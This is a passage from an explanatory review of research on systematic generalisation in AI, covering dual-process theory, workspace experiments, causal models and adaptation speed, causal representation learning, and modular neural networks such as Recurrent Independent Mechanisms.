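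Neural networks soon did much better. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) describes one that beat the human average on part of the same task. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tasks of this kind. As *Compositional-ARC* (2025) explains, they used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small problems to get better at learning new ones. Each problem required the network to work out a grammar from a few examples. The 2.5% score is therefore evidence about networks with no relevant experience, not about the limits of neural networks in general.

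Stephen Hanson objects that people aren't very good at this, and the human scores suggest he may be partly right. People made mistakes on about a quarter of the combined instructions, even with all the examples still on the screen. In the AIhub conversation, Hanson was just as doubtful about human explanations. He said that when people ask why a light came on, they are happy with the answer that someone must have switched something. He also said that nobody can explain to a beginner how to hit a tennis ball, and that the beginner has to learn by doing it a couple of hundred times. Bengio agreed with much of this. He regards a conscious explanation as one hypothesis out of a vast number, always incomplete and sometimes wrong, but useful because people can test it.

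### Are there really two systems?

In *The Insidious Number Two*, the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that researchers should stop dividing processes into two types. The division depends on four properties going together: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient, meaning that it takes little effort. Four yes-or-no properties can combine in 16 ways, but the division allows for only two. Melnikoff and Bargh say nobody has ever shown the properties to be correlated. Even the chatting driver is a mixed case, since the drive home is intentional and under control but takes hardly any effort.

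Five defenders of dual-process theory, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, replied that the theory needs only one defining difference between the two types of thinking, and that current theorists had already rejected the longer list of differences. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a single property that correlates with nothing else can't predict anything. They also quoted several of the five describing one type as fast and effortless and the other as slow and demanding.

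Bengio's lecture slides contain such a list, with "slow, logical, sequential, conscious, linguistic" on one side. His explanation to Hanson is easier to defend. He said that the brain is all one neural network, without a separate part for each system, and that "System 2" is a name for whatever passes through the bottleneck. On this account, some properties should still go together, since the contents of the bottleneck should be conscious, easy to report and slow to process, but not every process has to fall into one of two types. The account also resembles the view that Evans and Stanovich prefer in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), in which fast processes supply a default response and reasoning sometimes changes it. The driver who resists the usual turn at a road block fits both descriptions.

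### Looking for the workspace in the brain

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the workspace theory against a rival that places consciousness towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected the data. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

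Workspace theorists expected a brief burst of activity, called ignition, in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain when a picture appeared, and another when it disappeared, because both events change what a person is conscious of. In patients with electrodes inside the skull, 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared. None showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, since ten electrodes in visual areas showed them.

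Other results were mixed. Prefrontal activity showed whether a person was looking at a face or an object, but not which face or which object. In an exploratory analysis, the prefrontal cortex briefly synchronised with the areas that respond to faces and objects, at about the time the theory predicts. The rival theory also failed its own central test. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have since published a different interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice.

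Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested where and when the workspace should operate in the brain because the computational idea behind it is hard to test directly. A theorist could keep the idea of broadcasting and give up the claim about the prefrontal cortex. Bengio is interested in the computational idea, which this experiment hardly tests. The participants watched for known targets among clear pictures, so they did not need to combine old knowledge in a new way.

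### Does the engineering need the psychology?

Bengio's 2021 slides included part of a draft paper on neural networks with a shared workspace. In the draft, the researchers write that the theory's claim about consciousness is "not particularly relevant to our work". They can build such a network and measure its errors on unfamiliar data whether or not brains work the same way.

The psychology still affects which ideas seem worth trying. Engineers could build any number of inductive biases into a network, and Goyal and Bengio chose theirs largely because people seem to have them. If people cope with road blocks in some other way, there is much less reason to choose those biases, although people would still be proof that some learner can handle unfamiliar situations.

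Some items on the list have support from other fields. Bengio's assumption that a change starts with only a few variables rests partly on physics, because any action happens at a particular place and time and can directly affect only what is there. The consciousness prior depends more on psychology. Goyal and Bengio suggest that evolution kept working memory small because knowledge of the world is sparse, but it could be small for other reasons, such as the resources a larger one would need.

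Their second argument for sparse causes is that people can often make strong predictions in short sentences. But people may talk mostly about the parts of the world that fit into short sentences. Bengio acknowledged this in the AIhub conversation, saying that the assumption of sparse causes is often wrong because the world is more complicated, and that people leave the rest to intuition. In his example, anyone can say that a cat chased a squirrel up a tree, but how the two animals ran is hard to put into words.

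## Does knowing causes help a model adapt when the world changes?

In the drive-home example, a new rule about keeping lanes open changed only four of the model's 36 numbers. If Bengio is right that most changes affect only a few mechanisms, a model that represents each causal mechanism separately should often have only a few numbers to relearn, and a few new examples might be enough to do it.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

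A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Rain makes people open umbrellas, so the graph for these two variables is rain → umbrella. The probability of a complete situation is a product with one factor per variable, its probability given its direct causes:

P(rain, umbrella) = P(rain) × P(umbrella given rain)

Say it rains on 20% of days, and a passer-by has an open umbrella 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it is dry. The two factors are the probability of rain and the probability of an open umbrella given the weather. Each factor describes one mechanism, and the second describes how people react to the weather.

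P(umbrella) × P(rain given umbrella) gives the same joint distribution as P(rain) × P(umbrella given rain). Observations without interventions therefore can't show whether rain causes umbrellas or umbrellas cause rain, unless one assumes more about the mechanisms. The two models' predictions differ only under interventions. If someone opens every umbrella in town, only the umbrella factor changes in the causal model, so the chance of rain stays at 20%, whereas the model with the causal direction reversed predicts 69%.

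*Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, 2019), a set of slides for a talk at Stanford, assumes both that few mechanisms change at once and that mechanisms are independent, so changing one does not change the others. Independence alone would not be enough, because a hospital can still change many mechanisms in one year.

### Nine parameters or ninety-nine

The paper behind the talk, *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* by Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), studies a simple case with two variables, A and B, where A causes B and each can take 10 values.

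A table of 10 probabilities has 9 free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The A → B model has one such table for A and ten for B, one for each value of A, so it has 9 + 90 = 99 free parameters. The B → A model also has 99. After training on plenty of data, the two models do equally well on a test set from the same distribution.

Now suppose that an intervention changes how often each value of A occurs. In the A → B model only the table for A is out of date, so 9 parameters need relearning. In the reversed model, the table for B is wrong because B depends on A, and by Bayes' rule the ten tables for A given B are generally wrong as well. That model may have to relearn all 99. The umbrellas show the same thing on a small scale, if the climate changes so that it rains on 60% of days:

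| Probability | Before | After | Which model stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 60% | Rain → umbrella |
| Open umbrella, if it rains | 90% | 90% | Rain → umbrella |
| Open umbrella, if it is dry | 10% | 10% | Rain → umbrella |
| Open umbrella | 26% | 58% | Umbrella → rain |
| Rain, if the umbrella is open | 69% | 93% | Umbrella → rain |
| Rain, if it is not | 3% | 14% | Umbrella → rain |

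Gradient descent leaves the correct tables alone, on average, without anyone telling it which ones they are. Models of this kind store a score for each outcome and convert the scores into probabilities. Each rainy day pushes the score for "open, if it rains" by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the umbrella is open, and by 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 if it is shut. The average push is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

Rainy days are now three times as common, so there are three times as many pushes, but they still cancel out. In the reversed model, days with an open umbrella push the score for rain by 0.93 − 0.69 = 0.24 on average, and this continues until the model has caught up. Bengio and colleagues prove more generally that the expected gradient for a mechanism is zero if the model learned it correctly in training, gave it the right direct causes, and the mechanism itself did not change. A single example still moves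 the correct tables a little, so a model that sees only a handful of new cases picks up some noise.

In learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs often grows roughly in proportion to its number of free parameters. By that reasoning, the reversed model should need about 11 times as many examples.

### Using speed to find the direction of cause

If the right model adapts faster, the speed of adaptation can show which model is right. Bengio and colleagues give each model a short run of examples from the changed distribution. The model assigns a probability to each example before learning from it. The product of these probabilities is the model's score for the run, L, which is higher if the model adapts quickly.

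The learner's belief in A → B is σ(γ), where γ is an adjustable number and σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) turns it into a probability. After each run, gradient descent adjusts γ to reduce

R = −log[ σ(γ) × L(A → B) + (1 − σ(γ)) × L(B → A) ]

The slope of R with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two scores. If the belief starts out even, at γ = 0, and A → B scores higher in a run, with Δ = 2, the slope is 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, so γ and the belief in A → B both increase. The method is meta-learning, because an outer loop adjusts the structure of a model while an inner loop trains its parameters. It needs many changes of distribution, but it doesn't need information about what caused them.

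The researchers drew 100 random training distributions and changed the cause in 100 ways for each, making 10,000 runs. The A → B model adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, because both models can represent the new distribution once they have enough data. In a separate experiment, the probability assigned to the correct direction rose from 0.5 to almost 1 within 500 runs, whether the variables had 10 values or 100. Tests with continuous variables gave similar results.

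These tests all gave the learner A and B directly. In another test, the researchers mixed two variables by rotating them through 45 degrees, and the learner had to find an angle that undid the rotation while also working out which variable caused the other. It succeeded, but undoing the rotation required finding only one number. Bengio and colleagues call their work a first step and say that richer graphs and encoders have yet to be tried.

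### When the wrong model adapts faster

A year later Bengio helped to correct this argument. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out that counting parameters is not a rigorous way to predict speed, because the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T examples, the expected error that remains is at most

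(δ/c + c × B²) / (2√T)

Here c sets the step size and B limits the size of the gradient, and both can be the same for the two models. The remaining term is δ, the squared distance from the old parameters to the new ideal ones.

This analysis supports the original claim for an intervention on the cause. If each variable has K values, the reversed model's δ is at least K times the causal model's. But Le Priol and colleagues also consider an intervention on the effect, where something sets B without regard to A. The A → B model must then change all K of its tables for B to the same new table. If that table is extreme, all K must move far. The reversed model has only one table for B, so only one must move that far. Its K tables for A given B must also change to match the overall frequencies of A, but the distance they move doesn't depend on how extreme the new table for B is.

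The umbrellas again make this easier to see. The figures below are squared distances in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), starting from the original 20% chance of rain:

| What changes | Rain → umbrella | Umbrella → rain |
|---|---|---|
| It rains on 60% of days | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| People toss a coin to decide whether to open their umbrellas | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| A gale keeps 99% of umbrellas shut, whether or not it rains | 51.9 | 22.3 |

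To adapt to the gale, the model with cause and effect reversed has less than half as far to go as the causal model. Counting parameters would have led us to expect the opposite, because with 10 values per variable, an intervention like this leaves the causal model 90 parameters to relearn and the reversed model 99.

Le Priol and colleagues tested this on 100 random distributions over variables with 20 values. When they drew the distributions as the 2019 paper had, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The first gap was larger, so the causal model had the advantage on average when both kinds of change were equally common. They also drew distributions in a different way, so that ordinary data did not indicate the causal direction. The causal model then had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause,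 and neither model had an advantage after changes to the effect. The errors after changes to the effect were also so large that they obscured the useful signal.

This weakens the method for finding causes more than the idea that causal models adapt well. If the intervention is unknown, speed alone can't show whether a model adapted quickly because it has the right structure or because the intervention happened to suit it. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) later found that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models in its tests. Their updates were concentrated in the modules where the researchers had intervened, as the 2019 argument predicts.

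### Finding the variables in raw data

The individual pixels in a camera image don't cause anything interesting. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) divides causal representation learning into two steps: learning high-level features from raw data, and learning the causal relations between those features.

The first step is hard because many sets of features describe the same images equally well. Given pictures of two balls in a box, for example, a network could store the height of each ball, or the sum of the heights and the difference between them. It can redraw every picture perfectly from either pair. Lifting one ball changes only one of the heights but changes both the sum and the difference, so the change is sparse only when the network stores the heights.

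In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), a group that again includes Bengio, show that interventions can settle which description is right. Their main theorem concerns latent variables, such as the heights, that an unknown function turns into an observation, such as a picture. It has these conditions:

- The function is a polynomial of finite degree, and different values of the latent variables always give different observations.
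- The latent variables can vary in every direction, at least within some small region.
- For each variable to be recovered, there is a dataset in which it stays at one fixed value while the others still vary in every direction.

The learner trains an encoder, which turns observations into features, and a polynomial decoder, which turns features back into observations. It also requires one feature to stay constant throughout each interventional dataset. It can do this without being told which variable the intervention fixed or at what value. The theorem then guarantees that each such feature equals one of the true variables, apart from its order, zero point and unit.

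The first stage of the proof limits the form each feature can take. Suppose there is one latent variable z and the decoder has degree two. Perfect reconstruction requires the feature and its square to be polynomials in z of degree two at most. If the feature contained z², its square would contain z⁴, so the feature must be a straight-line function of z. With several variables, each feature is likewise a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The second stage uses the dataset where ball 2 stays at a fixed height. Suppose a feature is 3 × height of ball 1 + 2 × height of ball 2. Ball 1 still moves in that dataset, so the feature changes too, which breaks the requirement that it stay constant there. The weight on ball 1 must therefore be zero.

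The theorem assumes nothing about the probabilities of the latent variables or the arrows between them, so it is much more general than many earlier results, which needed such assumptions. Even if an intervention only weakens one ball's influence on the other, so that the second can reach any part of the box, the learner can still separate some groups of variables.

On artificial data with 6 or 10 latent variables and 200 measurements, the average correlation between the learned features and the true variables was between 60% and 80% before the researchers used the interventions. Afterwards it was between 95% and 100%. Pictures were harder, since the function that draws them is not a polynomial and one intervention per variable is no longer enough:

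| Interventions per variable | Balls placed independently | Linear influence of one ball on the other | Non-linear influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% | 42.7% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 73.9% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| 9 | 87.5% | 84.8% | 81.1% |

These pictures contained only two balls. In a hospital, nobody can hold one disease fixed at nine different levels while everything else varies. Ahuja and colleagues note that selecting existing images, such as photographs with the same background colour, can sometimes replace an intervention, but someone must already have thought of background colour as a variable. The experiments measured how well the encoder recovered the variables, not whether a network that uses them makes fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

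### What an agent that copes with every change must know

Bengio argues that causal knowledge helps a model adapt. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove a result in the opposite direction, from good adaptation to causal knowledge. They consider an agent whose score depends on its decision and on the state of the world. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible one. They assume that the agent has low regret after every intervention that resets or shifts any variable in its environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. If the agent's decisions are perfect, an observer can almost always use them alone to reconstruct the whole causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the score.

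An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a passer-by's umbrella is open. It learns that someone will force the umbrella open with probability q, and that otherwise the day will be dry. If umbrellas are open on 10% of dry days, the chance of an open one is q + (1 − q) × 0.1, which reaches 50% when q is 4/9. An observer who sees the agent switch its bet at 4/9 can work backwards to the 10%. Richens and Everitt look for such switching points across many mixtures of interventions and use them to recover the rest of the graph.

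They also show that, for imperfect agents, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak causal links may then disappear from the reconstruction. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The main illustration is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are at high risk without first experimenting on them. To do this well after any treatment, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that performs as well must know this too. The theorem covers an easier version of the task, in which the agent knows what has changed. An agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least the same knowledge.

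The theorem applies however the agent was trained, even if nobody built a causal graph into the network. It concerns the information in the agent's decisions, which could be spread through billions of parameters without an explicit graph. It supports Bengio's view of what a robust system must know, but gives no reason to prefer his way of building one. A large network trained on enough varied data might learn the same facts by itself, if they can be learned from that data. As the umbrella example shows, data from a single distribution may not reveal which variable is the cause. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt can contain a hidden problem of causal discovery.

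The set of changes is also extremely large. An agent that copes with only ten kinds of change out of thousands may need much less causal knowledge, and the theorem doesn't determine how much less. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a picture, though Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this limit. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title states that robust agents learn causal world models "even under mediation", meaning when their decisions do affect the environment. Richens and Everitt returned to the subject with two co-authors in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems of this type for decisions under uncertainty.

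### Causal features on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the title question in practice on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was a table with one row per person or case, drawn from several populations, so they could train models on some populations and test them on another. For each task, they consulted published research to sort the columns by their causal relation to the answer.

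One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes. Nastl and Hardt classified four of the 25 columns as clear causes: sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. They put obesity and diet in a wider group of "arguably causal" columns, because these affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. They classified high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes it.

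In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the best accuracy, to within the margin of error, on both familiar and new populations. Models that used the wider group of causes also did better than those that used only the clear causes. A smaller loss of accuracy in the move to a new population could still have made a causal model useful, but the model with all the columns lost significantly less in seven tasks. The model with only the clear causes lost less in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because it always predicted the most common answer. Adding anti-causal columns improved accuracy on the new population in all five tasks that had them.

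Invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and three related methods, which try to find stable features automatically, never beat ordinary training on the wider group of causes in the eight tasks with enough populations to test them. Algorithms for discovering causes usually found none, and one identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt probably misclassified some columns, so they repeated the tests with single columns removed or added, and with 500 random selections of columns for each task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where accuracy on the new population improved when they removed the column for the skill that the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, and they have no explanation for the improvement.

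They don't think these results contradict the theory. The usual guarantee for causal predictors requires that the data include all the direct causes of the outcome and that the mechanism stay the same in every population. Neither is likely in data about people. Small classes improved teaching in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California. The guarantee also concerns the worst case among arbitrarily large changes, and a method designed for that case can easily predict less accurately than others when the change is mild.

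In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal predictors had done especially badly. Many of the supposedly causal columns were the ones whose relation to the answer changed most between populations. In the income-prediction task, these included a person's race and place of birth. For many non-causal columns, the relation hardly changed. They argue that either the classification of columns as causal or non-causal was wrong, or causes missing from the table were affecting the results.

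They also ran an artificial test with the formula

y = a × x + s × b × r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the others, and s is 1 in training. When s was still 1 in the test, the model that used everything did better. When s was −1, the model that used only x did better. The size of the change needed is easy to calculate. If r is a single feature that is independent of x, the first model's error grows with (1 − s)² and the second model's with s², so ignoring r pays off only once s has dropped below one half. The formula treats x and r alike, apart from the fact that the weight on r can change. The test therefore demonstrates the value of stable features, whether or not they are causes.

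None of these comparisons used labelled examples from the new population, but engineers often have a few. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out when causal knowledge helps in that situation, for models that predict a number from a weighted sum of d features. In their example, a skin cancer model has to work on patients with a different skin tone. One symptom will certainly look different on these patients, and nobody knows whether another will. That leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of the disease and one that also uses the second symptom. The engineer trains both on the old patients and uses the new ones only to choose between them.

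This can reduce the number of new examples needed from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where ε is the acceptable error. With 50 features and an ε of 0.01, that is roughly 50 examples instead of 5,000, ignoring constant factors. The reduction requires a large old dataset, at least one good candidate, and a clear difference between the candidates' errors on the new patients. Kostin and colleagues prove that large changes in the mechanisms tend to produce clear differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the world has changed a lot. They also prove a minimum number of new examples that any algorithm needs to reliably choose the better of two candidates. It is on the order of 14 if their errors differ by 0.05 and about 700 if they differ by 0.001, though in the second case a wrong choice adds only 0.001 to the error.

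## Do networks built from separate modules recombine what they know?

The causal models in the last section store each mechanism in its own table, so changing one leaves the others intact. Bengio and his colleagues have tried to give neural networks a similar structure by dividing them into modules, parts with their own parameters that the network can use or leave idle. If one module learned how balls roll and another how they collide, the network might handle a new mixture of rolling and colliding balls by reusing both, which would be a case of systematic generalisation.

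### Questions about pairs that never occurred together

Anyone who knows the words can check whether there is a violin under a car, even if nobody has ever asked them to. In *Systematic Generalization* (2018), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues introduced a test of this ability called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs). Most of them worked at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also works, but he was not an author.

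Each SQOOP picture shows five characters, drawn from 36 letters and digits. The question is whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is there an A left of a B?" This gives 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. Both characters are always in the picture. When the answer is no, A is still left of some other character, and some other character is left of B, so the network has to find A and B and compare their positions.

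In the hardest version, each character that comes first in a question is paired with only one second character during training. A might appear only with B, and C only with K. The network trains on 144 questions, with about 7,000 pictures for each, and is tested on the other 4,896. Training covers every character and every relation, but the network may have learned a shortcut. If B always follows A, it can answer without reading the second character. Easier versions pair each first character with 2, 4, 8 or 18 others.

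Bahdanau and colleagues tested four general-purpose networks for answering questions about pictures. Two of them failed at every level of difficulty. The other two, FiLM and MAC, got fewer than 1% of answers wrong when training covered all pairs of characters. When each character appeared with only one partner in training, FiLM's error rate was 34.7% and MAC's was 13.7%, where guessing would give 50%. MAC's results varied widely between runs. In 3 of 15 runs its error rate was only about 0.5%, and in those runs different parts of the network had learned to focus on the two characters.

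The study compared other models with neural module networks, which assemble a new network for each question. For "A left of B", the first module depends on the word "A", the second on "B" and the third on "left of". In the tree layout, the first two modules look at the picture separately and pass their results to the third. The network with this layout answered almost perfectly, even in the hardest version of the test.

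Bahdanau and colleagues then connected the same three modules in a chain, each passing its result to the next. Accuracy on new pairs fell to barely above chance, and it was still poor with 18 partners. The chain learned the task easily when training covered all pairs, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. This is probably because the module for B in a chain is trained only on pictures that the module for A has already processed. If a question pairs B with C instead, that module receives an input unlike any it was trained on. In a tree, it receives the plain picture whatever the other character is.

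### Can training find the right layout?

The tree worked because the researchers knew how the questions were built. To test whether a network could find the right layout without that knowledge, they let it learn a probability for each of the two layouts. The table shows the results in the hardest version for two module designs, which differ in how many of their parameters depend on the words.

| Starting probability of the tree | Errors, Residual modules | Final probability of the tree | Errors, Find modules | Final probability of the tree |
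|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 8% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 56% | 0.8% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 96% | 0.4% | 100% |

A network that started with a 10% chance of using the tree layout ended up with the chain. Bahdanau and colleagues regard even 10% as lucky, since a harder task would have a vast number of possible layouts. Both layouts can fit the training questions, so the choice of architecture is underspecified too, and a low training loss gives little reason to prefer the layout that generalises.

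In another experiment they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to attend to. When each character had one partner in training, the average error rate was 27.2%. With two partners, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect. A little more variety in training was enough for this network to match words to the right modules, as long as the researchers supplied the layout.

*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) also found that module networks did better than FiLM and MAC on new combinations. But according to the paper, the comparison is not direct, because the module networks receive an ideal layout for each question and FiLM and MAC don't.

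### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

Bengio's group wanted modules that would divide up the work without a person assigning it. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues proposed a design in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), which Bengio supervised jointly with the causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf. They started from recurrent networks, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next in a set of numbers called the hidden state. In an ordinary recurrent network, every unit of the hidden state can influence every other, so 600 units have 360,000 connections. If the world consisted of six independent processes, training would have to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues instead split the state into six modules of 100 units, which leaves 60,000 connections inside the modules, and let the modules exchange only a limited amount of information.

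The modules choose their inputs by attention. Each module produces a query, a vector that describes what it is looking for, and each available item has a key, which describes the item, and a value, which holds its content. The result is a weighted average of the values:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. At every time step the network does the following:

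1. Each module compares its query with the current input and with a blank input made of zeros.
2. The modules that give the blank the least weight win the competition. The number of winners is fixed in advance, for example four out of six.
3. Each winner updates its own state using its own parameters. The others keep their states unchanged.
4. Each winner then uses attention to read from all the modules, including the idle ones, and adds what it reads to its state.

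Suppose the blank scores 0 for two modules, while the real input scores 2 for the first and −1 for the second. The first module gives the input a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the second gives it 0.27. If only one module can run, the first does. The second can still hold useful information from earlier, which the first can read in the last step.

### Longer delays, larger images and more balls

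In one test, networks read ten digits, then a stretch of blanks, and then had to reproduce the digits. They were trained with 50 blanks, and all of them were perfect at that length. With 200 blanks, the modular network had a loss of 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a transformer and 3.56 for an LSTM, an ordinary recurrent network, with the same number of units as the modular one.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the modules specialise, with different ones active during the blanks. Their controls make this less certain. A version with a single module and no competition for input had a loss of 0.2 on the long delay, so attention alone seems able to produce most of the improvement over the LSTM. However, versions with two modules and no competition did much worse, at 1.8 and 2.9. Communication between modules also mattered, since losses on the long delay ranged from 0.56 to 5.0 without it.

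For the second test, the researchers fed handwritten digits to the networks one pixel at a time. They trained the networks on images of 14 × 14 pixels, or 196 steps, and tested them on larger images of up to 576 steps.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
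| LSTM with 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

With four active modules, the network was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the LSTM or the transformer on images of 19 × 19 pixels, but with five it was less accurate than either. The number of active modules therefore matters a good deal, and the method does not determine it. At the largest image size, even the best version of the network got most digits wrong.

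The third test used videos of bouncing balls, which move independently except when they collide. After seeing 15 real frames, the network had to predict the next 35. Goyal and colleagues trained it on four balls and tested it on six to eight, then did the reverse. In another test, they hid part of the scene behind a "curtain". The modular network predicted the motion better than an LSTM in all these tests. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap, so the modular network's advantage did not come from size alone.

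To check whether each module followed one ball, the researchers gave each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the picture. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those whose strips contained balls. This pattern weakened as the predictions improved, probably because a network that can predict a ball's path doesn't need continuous visual input about it.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that competition between modules helps. Networks learned to control a simulated running animal by imitating an expert, and the researchers then disturbed its joints. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The modular network's reward fell from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of its six modules active, and from 5,500 to 2,700 with all six active. Both versions had the same modules, so the benefit came from leaving some of them idle.

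Each of these tests changes the length of a delay, the size of an image, the number of objects or the amount of noise. None withholds particular combinations from training, as SQOOP does, so they show robustness more than recombination.

### A shared workspace

The modules in the networks above exchange information in pairs. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) replaced these exchanges with a small shared memory, modelled on the global workspace theory of the brain. The modules compete to write into a few slots, and then every module reads from them. The contents of the slots persist from one step to the next and help determine which new information gets in.

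Communicating through shared slots saves computation. With 100 modules, pairwise attention needs 10,000 comparisons, while writing to and reading from eight slots needs about 1,600. The researchers also expect the messages' common format to help in new situations, as workspace theory suggests. In their example, a signal that something new has happened, such as an unfamiliar thud under the wheels, could be enough to interrupt a driver's usual routine.

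The best evidence that the memory should be small comes from the bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues measured how cleanly the network separated the balls from one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
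| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The researchers take the drop at ten slots as support for a narrow channel. But the network did worse with two slots than with no workspace.

Most of the other gains came on test data from the training distribution, and some were tiny. In a task of tracking a hidden object through a video, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.3%. The closest thing to an out-of-distribution test used Atari video games. Each network trained on one game for 10 million steps and then on another for 10 million more. Over 36 pairs of games, adding a workspace to the modular network raised the median score by 11% on the second game and 13% on the first. This is a useful improvement in learning one game after another, but it doesn't show that the networks could handle an unfamiliar game without practice.

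### Messages from a fixed vocabulary

Two people can communicate using the word "cat" even if they picture different animals. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to modules. Modules normally send each other lists of numbers that can take any values, so in a new situation a module may receive a message unlike any it has seen. The paper's method cuts each message into segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook that all modules share. If the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the segment (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). A slightly distorted version, (0.8, 0.3), also becomes (1, 0), which removes the distortion.

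The vocabulary can still express a great deal. With 30 entries and 15 segments there are 30¹⁵ possible messages, or about 14 thousand billion billion. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an average over n training examples can stray from the true average. With discrete messages, this limit grows with

√( (G × ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where G is the number of segments, L is the size of the codebook and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The length of the original message no longer matters. But the proof assumes that all examples come from one distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a new one.

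In one out-of-distribution experiment, a network that represents objects as linked nodes had to predict movement in eight Atari games, starting from a different point in each game than in training. Discrete messages raised its score (maximum 1) from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong and from 0.20 to 0.29 in Alien, but only from 0.92 to 0.95 in Boxing. Liu and colleagues count six of the eight improvements as statistically significant, but only five meet the usual 5% threshold on their own figures, and the gain in Boxing could easily be chance. Discrete messages also helped networks trained on scenes with five objects to predict scenes with three or two.

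The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose messages suit a fixed vocabulary, such as whether something blocks an object's path. Using the codebook to make other parts of the modular recurrent network discrete helped much less than using it on the messages. The researchers acknowledge that there is less reason to use the method if the modules haven't specialised.

### Do trained modules specialise?

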